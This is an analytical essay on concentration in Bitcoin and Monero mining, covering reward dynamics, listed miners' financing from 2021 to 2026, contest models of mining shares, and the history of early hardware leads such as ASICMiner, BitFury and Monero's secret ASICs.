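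Proof of stake is the purest case of equal reinvestment. A reward automatically becomes part of the winner's stake, so everyone's reinvestment rate is 100%. Outsiders can join only by buying coins that somebody already owns, so their money adds nothing to the total stake. With k = K = 1 and x = 0, the equation gives no growth in share, which matches Roşu and Saleh's average. Bitcoin miners don't have this protection from dilution, because outsiders can order new machines from the factory.

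A share that stays the same on average can still change a lot by luck. If two investors start with one coin each and each reward is one coin, an investor's final share is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. If they start with 1,000 coins each, their final shares will usually be within about two percentage points of half. Luck matters less when each reward is small compared with the number of coins that already exist.

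Tang (2022), in *Stability of Shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol*, found that very small holders' shares are much less stable. In a large network that pays one coin at a time, someone who starts with one coin has a 39% chance that their share will at least halve in the long run and a 13.5% chance that it will at least double. For holders of tiny fractions of a coin, the share almost always shrinks towards nothing, while a few very lucky holders gain enough to keep the average up.

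Tang also considered rewards that grow geometrically. One investor, determined by chance, then eventually ends up with practically all the coins. Average shares still don't change, so someone who starts with 10% of the coins has a 10% chance of being that investor. Concentration can thus arise without any advantage of size, provided each new reward stays large compared with the total of all earlier ones. Bitcoin's subsidy, by contrast, shrinks. In another version, where new investors keep joining and rewards decline fast enough, the founders' shares are eventually diluted.

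### How listed miners paid for their machines

Luck matters little to a mining company that belongs to a pool and earns thousands of coins a year. Its growth depends on how much it can spend, and publicly listed companies have to disclose where their money came from.

MARA Holdings, formerly Marathon Digital, is one of the largest Bitcoin miners. The table shows figures in millions of dollars from its filings, as compiled in edgar.tools' *MARA Holdings, Inc*. Equipment includes advance payments to suppliers.

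| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 159 | 118 | 388 | 656 | 907 | 2,228 |
| Spending on equipment | 709 | 525 | 187 | 1,068 | 560 | 3,049 |
| Equipment ÷ revenue | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Mining revenue minus cash operating costs | 132 | −58 | 70 | −52 | 94 | 186 |
| Sales of common shares | 312 | 361 | 608 | 1,852 | 569 | 3,702 |
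| Sales of convertible notes | 728 | 0 | 0 | 2,179 | 1,014 | 3,921 |

Over five years MARA spent $1.37 on equipment for every dollar of revenue, more than mining could have funded. Its coins, valued on the day it earned them, were worth $186 million more than its cash operating costs, a surplus equal to about 6% of its equipment spending. Those costs include nearly $200 million of deposits, and excluding them would raise the surplus to about an eighth of equipment spending. Investors and lenders provided $7.6 billion.

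MARA did not spend all of that on machines. It also spent $2.6 billion buying bitcoin on the market, and it used some of the money to pay its operating costs so that it could keep the coins it mined. In 2025 its reinvestment rate was 0.62, close to the 0.6 in the worked example, but operating costs took about nine tenths of its mining revenue, so even this moderate rate depended mostly on money from elsewhere.

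MARA Holdings mined 8,799 coins in 2025, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). That was equal to about 5.4% of the coins the network issued that year.

CleanSpark followed a similar path. It earned $717 million from mining in the four fiscal years to September 2024, according to the accounts on edgar.tools. Stocknear's *CleanSpark Inc. (clsk) Cash Flow Statement Analysis* lists capital expenditures of $1.53 billion over the same period. More than half of this spending fell in the last year, when the company issued about $1.24 billion of shares, according to Weiss Ratings.

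In April 2025 CleanSpark announced that it had reached "escape velocity", meaning that mining could pay for its operations, add to its bitcoin holdings and contribute to expansion. This is the closest any miner has come to describing the loop in which revenue buys machines that bring in more revenue. The company's results that fiscal year partly supported the claim. It increased its hashrate from 27.6 to 50 EH/s without issuing new shares, according to Blockspace's *CleanSpark reports $766M revenue for FY 2025, 43% increase in contracted power*. But it also relied on outside capital. Stockopedia puts its net cash from financing that year at $689 million, nearly as much as its revenue.

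CleanSpark's revenue fell by 25% to $577 million in the year to September 2026, as bitcoin's price and the company's output both declined. The company lost $987 million that year but still held $1.1 billion in bitcoin, according to Baird's *Bitcoin miner CleanSpark swings to $987 million annual loss* (2026). About two thirds of the loss came from writing down the value of its coins, according to CFi.CN's *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (2026), and the company now plans to sell most of the coins it mines to pay for daily operations. In the release announcing these results, CleanSpark (2026) described itself as a data center developer.

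The pattern was common across the industry. TheEnergyMag reported that ten listed miners sold nearly $2 billion of shares in the quarter before the April 2024 halving (*Mining Pubcos Raised $2B in Pre-Halving Quarter*, 2024). It counted another $1.6 billion in the following quarter (*Bitcoin Miners Raised $2.1B Since Q2 via Stocks*, 2024). It put share sales in the second half of 2024 at $2.8 billion, and borrowing in the whole year at $5.27 billion (*Bitcoin Miners Go All In with 100k BTC and $4.6B in Debt*, 2025).

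That makes nearly $12 billion of outside capital in 2024. Bitcoin issued about 214,000 coins that year, worth roughly $14 billion at an average price of around $65,000. So little more than a dozen companies raised an amount equal to more than four fifths of all miners' revenue from new coins. Some of the money paid for bitcoin, land and data centres, so the $12 billion is an upper limit on what it added to spending on machines. Even a quarter of it would have matched the outside capital in the worked example, which turned an 8% gain in share into an 8% loss.

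Much of the borrowing took the form of convertible bonds, which the lender can exchange for shares. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, listed miners completed at least 18 such deals and raised more than $11 billion, according to TheEnergyMag's *Charting Bitcoin Miners' $11 Billion* (2025). Lenders accept little or no interest on these bonds because they hope the shares will rise, so miners could expand at times when new machines barely paid for themselves.

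Cango was a Chinese car-finance company until it moved into mining in late 2024. In its first quarter as a miner, it spent $63.2 million, nearly twice its revenue from the previous four quarters combined, to produce 933.8 coins, and it sold none of them. TheEnergyMag calculated that running its machines cost about $42 per PH/s per day, when hashprice was $46. That margin could have paid for very little growth. But Cango did not need mining revenue to get started, and every machine it ran reduced the number of coins earned by miners who depended on that revenue.

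Outside funding can also shrink quickly. MARA raised a total of $3.95 billion in 2024, after repayments, but only $78 million in the twelve months to June 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *MARA Holdings, Inc. (MARA)*. In those twelve months it sold $249 million of shares and repaid more debt than it took on. The network's difficulty stopped setting records at about the same time, in October 2025. The falling coin price could explain both, since it made machines less profitable and mining shares less attractive. But a miner with its own cash would have found it easier to increase its share of the network in 2026 than in 2024, when its competitors were spending their investors' money.

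## How much cheaper a miner must be to dominate

A miner can buy a large share of the network with investors' money, but it will keep that share only if it earns enough to replace its machines as they age. A miner with lower costs than its rivals can keep replacing its machines for longer, and it has reason to run more of them than its rivals do. How many more depends on its cost advantage, the percentage by which its cost per unit of hashrate is below a rival's.

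Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, worked this out using the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of contests over a fixed prize. Each miner chooses how much hashrate to buy and pays its own unit cost, *c*, which covers both the machines and their power. Its share of the prize equals its share of the hashrate.

### Why the last machine earns less for a large miner

Suppose the network consists of 100 identical machines, so that each earns 1% of the prize. One miner adds a machine.

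| Machines the miner already owns | Share before | Share after | Gain from the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.98% | 0.98 points |
| 33 | 33.00% | 33.66% | 0.66 points |
| 50 | 50.00% | 50.50% | 0.50 points |
| 90 | 90.00% | 90.10% | 0.10 points |

The new machine earns the same amount whoever buys it. But it lowers the earnings of the other 100 machines, and a miner that owns 90 of them bears most of that loss. In general, an extra unit of hashrate is worth, to a miner, its normal earnings multiplied by the fraction of the network that other miners own.

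A miner keeps buying until that value falls to its unit cost. Arnosti and Weinberg proved that there is exactly one outcome in which every miner has stopped at the right point:

share = 1 − c ÷ c*

Here c* is the cost above which no one takes part. It is also what a unit of hashrate earns, which makes it the model's version of hashprice. It settles wherever the shares add up to 100%, so if *n* miners take part,

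c* = sum of their unit costs ÷ (n − 1)

If n miners have equal costs, each holds 1/n of the hashrate, and together they spend (n − 1) ÷ n of the prize, as before. If their costs differ, each miner's profit margin equals its share of the hashrate. After all costs, a miner with 5% of the hashrate keeps 5% of its revenue, and a miner with a third of the hashrate keeps a third.

### A leader and four rivals

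Take a leader with a unit cost of 0.8 and four rivals with unit costs of 1.0.

1. The costs add up to 4.8, and there are five miners, so c* = 4.8 ÷ 4 = 1.2.
2. The leader's share is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or one third. Each rival's is 1 − 1.0 ÷ 1.2, or one sixth.
3. The leader spends two thirds of its revenue and the rivals spend five sixths of theirs. Together they spend seven ninths of the prize.
4. The leader keeps one ninth of the prize as profit, as much as its four rivals combined.

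So being 20% cheaper gives the leader twice the hashrate of any rival and four times the profit, but nowhere near a majority. The same formula gives the share for other costs:

| Leader's unit cost | Share against four rivals at 1.0 | Share against unlimited rivals at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | close to 0% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.57 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 90% |

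In the last column, newcomers with a cost of 1.0 can join without limit, so they push c* down to 1.0 and the leader's share equals its cost advantage. Under free entry, a miner would need half the costs of everyone else to hold half the network, and a tenth of their costs to hold 90%. The size of the prize doesn't affect these shares, because if it doubles, every miner doubles its hashrate.

Arnosti and Weinberg drew a gloomier conclusion from the same formula. A miner's share is always at least as large as its cost advantage over any competitor that is still mining. A miner will take part if the cost advantages of all the cheaper miners over it add up to less than 100%, and stay out otherwise. For example, three miners that are 20% cheaper and five that are 10% cheaper would keep it out, since their advantages add up to 110%.

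Cost differences of that size arise easily in mining. If electricity is half of a miner's total cost, paying four cents per kilowatt-hour instead of five cuts that total by 10%, and ten such miners would shut out everybody who pays five cents. In one of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, no miner's cost is more than twice the lowest, but only seven take part, however many want to, and the two with the lowest costs hold over two thirds of the network. In the model, therefore, a few miners can easily divide the network among themselves, but one miner would find it hard to take nearly all of it.

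### Economies of scale

The analysis so far assumes that a miner's unit cost doesn't depend on its size. But large miners may get discounts on machines and power, and can cool and house machines more cheaply. Arnosti and Weinberg model this by making rewards proportional to investment raised to a power α slightly above 1, so doubling an investment more than doubles its weight in the division of rewards.

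A miner with share *s* then spends α × s × (1 − s) of the prize. It receives *s*, so it makes a loss unless α × (1 − s) is at most 1. This sets a minimum size for anyone who takes part:

smallest share = 1 − 1 ÷ α

and since shares can't add up to more than 100%, there is room for at most α ÷ (α − 1) miners, even if all of them are equally efficient.

| α | Fall in unit cost when a miner doubles in size | Smallest possible share | Most miners possible |
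|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.7% | 1% | 101 |
| 1.05 | 3.2% | 5% | 21 |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 9% | 11 |
| 1.25 | 12.9% | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 29.3% | 50% | 2 |

If α is above 2, the contest has no stable outcome of this kind, because the best response to any rival is either to outspend it slightly or to give up.

Economies of scale also weaken the link between low cost and size. When α is 2, two established miners can keep out a newcomer whose costs are up to 29% lower than theirs, because the newcomer would have to start on a huge scale to benefit from its efficiency. Without economies of scale, the cheapest miner always takes part and is always the largest. (AI developers may have larger economies of scale than miners do.)

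Bitcoin itself gives large miners at least one advantage. A new block takes a few seconds to reach everyone, and a rival sometimes finds a competing block before it does. Only one of the two enters the ledger, and the other earns nothing. A miner knows about its own blocks immediately and keeps building on them, so a large miner wastes less work and wins more of these ties. Sakurai and Shudo (2025), in *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining Induced by Blockchain Forks*, showed that earnings per unit of hashrate rise linearly with a miner's share of the network. With a delay of six seconds, the slope is about 0.02, so a miner with a 30% share earns roughly 0.6% more per unit than a tiny one.

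That is a very small advantage, and a tiny miner can get most of it by joining a large pool, since a pool acts as a single miner in these ties. Discounts on power and machines probably matter more. But Bitcoin has many miners with far less than 1% of the network, and they could not survive in the model if α were even 1.01. Either the economies of scale for machine owners are tiny, or something missing from the model limits the large ones.

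### What holds the cheapest miner back

Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, argued that capacity is the missing factor. Cheap electricity is limited, and a mining company's contract with its supplier usually caps how much it can draw. A miner that pays three cents per kilowatt-hour at one site may not find another site at that price. In their model, each extra unit of hashrate therefore costs a miner more than the one before.

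Suppose costs rise with size at the same rate for the leader and its four rivals, so that the leader's first unit costs 0.8 and its last costs 1.0. The leader's share falls from 33% to 28%. If the prize then grows tenfold, every miner expands, the leader uses up its cheap power sooner than the others, and its share falls to 22%, close to the 20% it would hold with no cost advantage.

Capponi and colleagues fitted their model to Bitcoin in 2020 and early 2021, using 20 miners with costs evenly spaced from $0.0355 per TH/s per day up to the break-even level of about $0.167. With limited capacity, all but the least efficient mine, and the largest holds 10% of the network. Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, given the same costs, would leave only four miners, the largest with 42%. The comparison shows how much concentration depends on capacity, but it isn't evidence for either model, because Capponi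 and colleagues assumed the number of miners and chose the strength of the capacity limit to match the network's actual hashrate.

Their statistical test provides some independent support. When the mining reward rose by 10% in one quarter, hashrate rose by only about 3% in the next, on top of its usual growth. Without capacity limits, the two should rise in proportion. But late machine deliveries would produce the same pattern, so the test is weak evidence of what a miner can do over several years.

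In the model, miners can also buy new hardware before they compete, and this investment favours miners who are behind rather than the leader. A miner gains from an upgrade in proportion to how far its costs are above those of the newest machine. If upgrading is moderately expensive, each miner closes half of that gap. Suppose the leader, with costs of 0.8, already runs the newest machines and so gains nothing. Its rivals' costs fall from 1.0 to 0.9, and its share drops from 33% to 27% even if power is unlimited. Capacity limits strengthen the effect, because smaller miners have more room to expand after they upgrade.

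This result requires miners to differ in efficiency to begin with, since equally efficient miners gain equally and their shares stay the same. It also requires that everyone can buy the newest machine at the same time. A miner that got better chips a year before its rivals, or kept them to itself, would increase its lead for as long as it alone had them.

Capponi and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 48 mining organisations in which small and large miners differed most in how much they worried about finding capital for new equipment. In the model, upgrades are more expensive for inefficient miners, but those miners can always raise the money. If some of them can't in practice, investment could widen the gap.

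Capponi and colleagues also found that when a rival's costs rise, a miner with less than half of the network runs more machines, but one with more than half runs fewer. For example, a miner with a unit cost of 0.4 holds 64% of the network against four rivals with unit costs of 1.0. If the rivals' costs rise to 1.2, the miner's share grows to 69%, even though it cuts its own hashrate by 8%. Its machines were mostly competing with each other for the reward, so it saves money by running fewer when its rivals weaken. In a contest for a fixed prize, a dominant miner has no reason to keep expanding just for the sake of its lead.

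### Pools and owners

The best-known figures on concentration in mining are about pools. When Arnosti and Weinberg wrote in 2018, four pools found more than half of all blocks. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the top four pools had over 65% of the hashrate. The two largest, Foundry USA (not a chip foundry) and AntPool, had about 43% between them.

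These numbers are weak evidence of who has the lowest costs, because a pool's operator doesn't own most of the machines in it. Members can move to another pool by changing a setting. GHash.io, a pool that belonged to the exchange CEX.io, briefly reached about half of the network's hashrate in mid-2014. As Capponi and colleagues note, it seems to have had no intention of attacking the network, but miners complained and left anyway. GHash.io promised to stay below 40%, and by the end of 2015 it had stopped mining.

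A prominent Bitcoin developer sold half of his coins over the episode, and the price reportedly slipped from $633 to $600. Arnosti and Weinberg acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of reaction, since it assumes that the coin's price doesn't depend on who mines it. If buyers lose confidence when one miner dominates, the price falls and that miner's rewards are worth less. A miner that owned half of the machines would face the same problem, and it couldn't lose them overnight the way a pool can when its members leave.

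Ownership is harder to measure, but pools pay their members in bitcoin, and the public ledger records the payments. Tracing these payments from most of the large pools to individual miners shows that fewer than 50 miners usually controlled half of the network between 2015 and 2017. The number rose to about 250 at the beginning of 2018, after a boom in the coin's price, and fell below 50 again by the end of 2020. Including the pools that this method misses would probably raise the 2020 figure to between 55 and 60. Ownership may have been more concentrated than this, because about half of the payments went to accounts at exchanges, where one owner with several accounts is counted as several miners.

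The top 0.1% of miners held close to half of the capacity, but this group consisted of 55 to 60 miners who averaged just under 1% each. Concentration rose when the coin's price fell and after each halving, because small miners left while the large ones stayed. This fits Capponi and colleagues' model, in which a smaller prize drives out inefficient miners. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, the size of the prize doesn't affect concentration.

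### The largest owners in 2025 and 2026

Listed companies report their own hashrate, which gives more recent figures. In September 2025, MARA ran 53.3 EH/s, CleanSpark 45.6 and Cango 44.7, according to TheEnergyMag (2025). These were about 5.2%, 4.4% and 4.3% of the network. The largest listed miners together held 31.6%, up from 22% a year earlier. Core Scientific, the largest miner of all in 2021, was down to about 1%.

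The ranking changed again within a year. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* reported that Bitdeer had reached 63 EH/s, or 6.6% of the network, by the second quarter of 2026. Cango had lost nearly two thirds of its hashrate in six months and was heading for an estimated 16.5 EH/s. Fortune's *MARA Holdings* put MARA's share at up to 8% in March 2026. Bitdeer mined 1,355 coins in September, according to NewsBTC's *Bitdeer Reports 1,355 Bitcoin Mined In September While Building AI Capacity* (2026), or about a tenth of what the network issued that month. That seems to be the largest share of any listed miner in these two years, though private owners don't have to publish theirs.

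If Arnosti and Weinberg's formula held exactly, a 10% share would mean Bitdeer's costs were 10% below those of the least efficient miner still in business. Real cost differences are much larger. The newer of the two Bitmain machines that Belov compared uses 41% less electricity per guess than the older one, before counting any difference in power prices. Capacity limits plausibly explain why such differences have not produced a miner with 40% of the network.

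But in both models the largest miner also has the lowest costs, which doesn't describe the largest companies in 2025. MARA and Cango had running costs close to their mining revenue and had grown with outside capital, so their shares of mining reflected how much investors were willing to spend as well as how cheaply the companies could mine.

Bitdeer is closer to the leader described in the models because it makes its own machines and so avoids another manufacturer's markup, but its size has not made it very profitable. In the third quarter of 2026 it mined 3,855 coins, including those from machines it runs with partners, or about 9% of the network's new coins. Under the models, a miner of that size would have a margin of at least 9% after all costs. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) put its gross profit at $10.8 million, about 3%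 of revenue, and its net loss at $125.5 million. Those results include its other businesses, such as AI services, so they don't show what it earned from mining alone.

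## How long early leads in mining chips lasted

Capponi and colleagues found that a better machine helps the miners who are behind when everyone can buy it on the same day. But in the early years only a few miners had the better equipment, and the value of their lead depended on how long it lasted.

A miner has a private technical lead when machines or software that its rivals can't get let it make guesses more cheaply than they can. The lead begins when the miner starts using the better equipment and ends when rivals run something as good. Its size is the saving per guess, though for the earliest leads the miner's share of the network is easier to find. A manufacturer that sells its best machine to anyone can lead other manufacturers without giving any of its customers a lead over the others.

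### A lead made of software

The first big lead came from software for existing chips. In the summer of 2010, most miners used the CPUs of laptops and old desktop computers, but a forum user called ArtForz wrote his own program for mining on graphics cards. *Visualizing sidechains and tabulating the aggregate losses of UTXOs (bitcoins)* (2014), a blog post that pieces together his record from forum posts and chat logs, quotes him as saying that the first working version took about 12 hours. By 23 September he was making about 2 billion guesses per second, or 30% of the network's total, and had mined roughly 16% of all new coins in the nine weeks since he started.

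Other people published graphics-card software in September and October. ArtForz kept buying cards, and by mid-December his farm was nearly eight times as fast as in September, but his share had fallen to about 18%. In August 2011 he put it at less than 1%. He had been almost the only person mining with graphics cards for two or three months, though another miner, Laszlo Hanyecz, seems to have used a card two months before him. Once the software was public, anyone could use the same method with a card from a shop, and he couldn't use the coins he had earned to stop them.

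### The first ASIC race

An ASIC takes more than 12 hours to develop, and its designer has to pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, at least a few hundred thousand dollars before the first chip exists. Foundries offer several generations of manufacturing process, named by a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process, whose chips generally use less energy per guess but cost more to develop.

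Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that had sold the most successful FPGA miners, started taking orders for ASIC machines in June 2012. According to Taylor, its prices implied that the machines would mine 20 to 50 times as many coins per dollar as graphics cards. Customers ordered more than $250,000 worth on the first day, about half the cost of preparing a chip for production on the company's 65 nm process. Butterfly Labs meant to deliver in November, but its chip used four to eight times more power than expected. The company had to redesign every machine around the chip, and clearing the backlog took nearly a year.

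Butterfly Labs' announcement had brought in competitors. Three Chinese entrepreneurs founded ASICMiner in July 2012, partly to prevent Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier and controlling the block chain. They raised about $160,000 by selling shares online, and planned to keep their machines and mine for the shareholders. Avalon, another Chinese project, sold 300 machines for $1,300 each before building them, which covered the $200,000–300,000 cost of developing the chip, according to mrb's *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*. Both teams used old, cheap processes (130 nm for ASICMiner and 110 nm for Avalon) to get a working chip quickly. A fourth project, bASIC, ran into technical problems, lost customers to its rivals and shut down.

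Avalon delivered first, on 30 January 2013, when the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik received a machine that made 66 billion guesses per second. It earned about 15 coins on its first day. It paid for itself in nine days, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *ASICMiner Starts Hashing* (2013). ASICMiner had its first machines running by 14 February, so Avalon's lead lasted fifteen days.

Avalon did not even use those days for itself, because it owed its first batch of machines to the customers who had paid for the chip. *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), pointed out that about 300 of the machines would exceed the hashrate of the entire network. If Avalon had kept the first batch, it would have held about half of all hashrate. It later sold more than a million loose chips to people who designed their own machines around them.

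Late delivery hurt Butterfly Labs' customers badly. In mid-February 2013 the whole network made about 25 trillion guesses per second, and the company's $1,299 machine, rated at 60 billion, would have mined between eight and nine coins a day. By mid-July the network had grown about ninefold, and the same machine would have mined less than one coin a day.

### ASICMiner mines for itself

Of the three companies, ASICMiner most closely resembles an AI developer building up its own compute, because it planned to keep its chips. Bitcoin Magazine reported in February that the company's first batch would reach over 12 TH/s and that a foundry was already producing chips for another 50 TH/s. If all of these chips had started mining on the day of the report, ASICMiner would have had about 70% of the network's hash rate.

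ASICMINER never came close to that on any date for which a figure survives. *ASICMINER Weekly Write-Up*, a newsletter for shareholders, estimated the company's share at 15.3% on 3 July, 19.3% on 10 July and 13.2% on 17 July (Aahzmundus, 2013). By 10 July the network had grown to about 206 TH/s, so the company's share that day corresponds to about 40 TH/s, less than two thirds of what it had planned in February.

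The true peak may have been higher. In July, shareholders asked whether ASICMiner was also selling hashrate to other pools, which these estimates might miss. In November, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd (2013) recalled in *we can all relax now* that ASICMiner had been large enough a few months earlier for an attack that seems to have required roughly 30% of the network. A lecture from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX says ASICMiner's machines peaked at about 40% but doesn't say when, and the figure could include machines the company had sold.

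ASICMiner lost its lead for two reasons. It struggled to expand its data centre, as Taylor recounts, so it began selling hardware that it could have mined with. It first sold circuit boards from the data centre, and then a USB stick with a single chip, about half as fast as a $450 graphics card. It was also slow to replace its chip. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* shows that it cancelled a 65 nm successor and released its next chip, at 40 nm, in March 2014, fifteen months after the first. Several rivals had 28 nm chips by then.

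The early shareholders still did very well, since shares that cost a tenth of a bitcoin in 2012 were worth more than four bitcoins in July 2013. But being first did not keep the company in business. Its founders later disappeared, according to CoinDesk's *Most Influential in Blockchain 2017 #10*.

### A better design on an older process

The first ASICs only had to beat graphics cards, but later ones had to beat other ASICs. BitFury's 55 nm chip was the first to do so, in June 2013. Its designer, Valery Nebesny, laid out the chip by hand instead of leaving most of the work to software. Other chips passed each guess down a long line of circuits, one for each step of the hash function, while BitFury's reused the same circuits. BitFury also wired its chips in series, which removed the need for the power converters that made up 20–40% of a machine's cost.

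The figures below come from Taylor's measurements and specifications, with most of the dates from Bitcoin Wiki.

| Chip | Process | Introduced | Energy per trillion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASICMiner's first | 130 nm | December 2012 | 7,600 joules |
| BitFury's first | 55 nm | June 2013 | 800 joules |
| CoinTerra's and HashFast's | 28 nm | November and December 2013 | over 1,100 joules |
| Later chips by Bitmain and others | 28 nm | from about April 2014 | 700 joules |
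| Bitmain's, in the Antminer S9 | 16 nm | 2016 | 98 joules |

BitFury's chips were therefore nine times as energy-efficient as ASICMiner's at the start. A large data-centre company had paid for the chip's development and received the first 40,000 chips. Each made 2.5 billion guesses per second, for a total of 100 TH/s, about half the whole network's hash rate in early July. GHash.io described itself as a private pool for BitFury machines, and in November Todd put its share at 22%.

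Six months after BitFury's launch, its advantage was down to about 30% over the new 28 nm chips, and within about ten months it was gone. The lead still lasted long enough to help ruin two competitors, HashFast in San Francisco and CoinTerra in Austin, which had used a newer process and expected to be ahead. Their machines cost less per unit of hashrate than BitFury's but ran so hot that they needed water cooling. By the time they shipped, BitFury had been adding its more efficient chips to the network for several months. Taylor names this head start as one cause of both companies' failure. Each company had also begun work on a 16 nm chip, but neither chip went into production.

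KnCMiner, a Swedish company, kept up with the newest processes for longer than either. It had a 28 nm chip in October 2013, before HashFast and CoinTerra, and a 20 nm chip in June 2014. It announced a 16 nm chip in February 2015. CoinDesk attributes its eventual bankruptcy partly to lawsuits and poor performance. A company could reach each new process early and still not survive, because its lead lasted a few months at most and it had to pay for another chip straight away.

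By 2017 Taylor had counted more than 37 attempts to build a Bitcoin ASIC. He named only BitFury and Bitmain as the main known contenders with 16 nm chips, and Bitmain went on to dominate the business for several years. Taylor also mentions evidence that 21 Inc, an American company, had a 22 nm chip around December 2013, well before others brought out 20 nm and 16 nm chips, but kept the details secret. If that is right, its lead may have been longer than those of companies that sold their chips, but outsiders can't measure it. A miner that kept its chips secret could therefore probably hold a lead for longer than the known cases suggest.

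### Monero's secret ASICs

Monero is a cryptocurrency launched in 2014 whose supporters wanted it to be minable on ordinary computers. Its mining puzzle, CryptoNight, needed a lot of fast memory, which was supposed to make ASICs too expensive to be worth building. In early 2018 it emerged that somebody had built ASICs anyway and been mining with them in secret.

The main account comes from David Vorick, the lead developer of the storage network Sia and founder of a company that makes mining machines. *ASICs and Mining Centralization* (2018) quotes from his post. Vorick's sources told him that the secret mining began in early 2017. He reported an estimate that these machines made up more than half of Monero's hashrate for almost a year before anyone noticed. Their owners didn't sell any, so competitors had no product to take apart and no reason to think the chip was possible. AI developers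 sometimes keep their strongest models for internal use in a similar way.

Monero's developers then created an unusually good test of the claim. In February 2018, *PoW change and key reuse* (dEBRYUNE and dnaleor, 2018) announced that the project would respond to any threat from ASICs by changing the puzzle slightly. A CPU or graphics card needs only new software to follow the change. An ASIC has the old puzzle built into its circuits, so the network rejects every block it finds after the change.

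Hacker Noon's *Opportunistic investigation of Monero miners during March 2018 network update* described before the update how changes in the hashrate could indicate whether ASICs were mining Monero. If there were no ASICs, the hashrate might dip for a few hours or days while people updated their software, then recover. If there were many, it would drop sharply and stay down, because redesigning a chip would take months. The article suggested comparing the hashrate before the update with the level five to ten days afterwards.

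Monero's developers changed the puzzle on 6 April 2018, and more than half of the hashrate vanished at once. *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser* (2018) puts the loss at almost 80%. This fits Vorick's figure of over half better than it fits the explanation most miners had preferred, that a rising coin price had attracted new graphics cards. Their explanation was reasonable at the time, because Monero's price had risen about fortyfold in the year to February 2018, while its hashrate had grown more than twelvefold.

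Some of the missing hashrate came from computers that criminals had infected with Monero-mining malware, which also needed updating, rather than from ASICs. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) found that about 72% of these malware campaigns stopped at the April change. Most campaigns were tiny, but ten of the fifteen largest also stopped. Nobody knows how much of the network's hashrate they had supplied, so the drop is more an upper limit on the ASICs' share than an estimate of it.

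The drop also doesn't show how long the ASICs had been on the network, and Vorick's account looks weaker on this point. TFTC's newsletter *Issue 392 Historical Nonces* examined the nonces in Monero's blocks. Winning nonces should be spread evenly over their range, but a chip that searches the range in a fixed order can leave a pattern. Such a pattern appeared some time after block 1,400,000. Monero adds a block every two minutes, so the pattern began at most about 200 days before the rule change at block 1,546,000. A few early machines might not have shown up in the data, but machines with half of the hashrate should have. The evidence therefore better supports ASICs holding a majority of the hashrate for about six months than for a year.

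The majority may not have belonged to a single miner either. On the podcast Unchained, Vorick said several groups had been mining in secret, although he couldn't reveal how he knew. Suspicion fell on Bitmain, among others. In *The Ledger*, Hackett, Roberts and Wieczner (2018) asked Bitmain's co-founder Jihan Wu whether the company ever mined with new machines before selling them. Wu said it ran only small tests, and that many people could design a chip for Monero. Vorick and Wu both had a commercial interest in what they said, since Vorick's company competed with Bitmain.

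Competitors appeared in March 2018, when Baikal announced a machine that it said was 25 times as fast as a graphics card, and Bitmain and others followed within days. But the Monero project had already announced that it would change its mining puzzle, and several of these machines would ship only after the change. Their makers may have decided to sell because the chips were about to lose most of their value. Few buyers could have mined Monero with them before April. The lead ended because Monero's developers and users collectively decided to make the machines useless.

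They changed the puzzle again in October 2018, and within a few months new ASICs made up an estimated 85% of the hashrate, according to CryptoSlate's *Analysis Suggests that 85 Percent of Monero Network is Dominated by ASICs*. After another change in March 2019, the hashrate fell by 83%, according to CryptoGlobe's *Monero's Hashrate Plummets Over 80% After Hard Fork Curbs ASIC Mining* (2019). The close match suggests that the estimate, which also came from nonce patterns, was about right, and that by 2019 chip designers needed only a few months to catch up with a new puzzle.

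Bitcoin's users could in principle also change the mining algorithm to shut out a dominant miner, but that would make every honest miner's machines worthless too. Such a change was practical for Monero because most of its supporters mined on equipment that would still work afterward.

### The dispute over covert AsicBoost

In April 2017 the Bitcoin community argued about a secret advantage from AsicBoost, a shortcut in computing the hash. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte chunks, so the 80-byte summary of a block spans two, with the nonce in the second. If a miner can find several versions of the summary that differ only in the first chunk, it can do part of the work on the second chunk once and reuse the result for all of them. The covert method finds such versions by rearranging the transactions in the block, which leaves no obvious trace.

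*Inhibiting a covert attack on the Bitcoin POW function*, by the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, proposed a rule to block the covert method. Maxwell estimated that the method could save a miner up to 30% of its energy costs, though closer to 20% in practice, and said that reverse engineering had found it built into a particular mining chip. The method also conflicted with a planned upgrade to Bitcoin, so a miner who used it would have had a hidden reason to oppose the upgrade. Bitmain, the obvious suspect, replied that it had tested AsicBoost on Bitcoin's test network but had never used it on the real one.

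Bitmain's chips supported the shortcut, but no public evidence settled whether the company used it. Even if it did, the advantage was modest. If electricity makes up half of a miner's costs, saving 20–30% of it lowers the total by 10–15%. By Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, that would support a share of 10–15% under free entry. The upgrade took effect in August 2017 and made the covert method much less practical. An open version of AsicBoost later became a standard feature of mining machines.

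### What cut the leads short

| Lead | Size | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtForz's graphics-card program | About 30% of the network | Two or three months | Others published similar software |
| Avalon's first ASIC | Only ASIC in use | Fifteen days | ASICMiner started mining |
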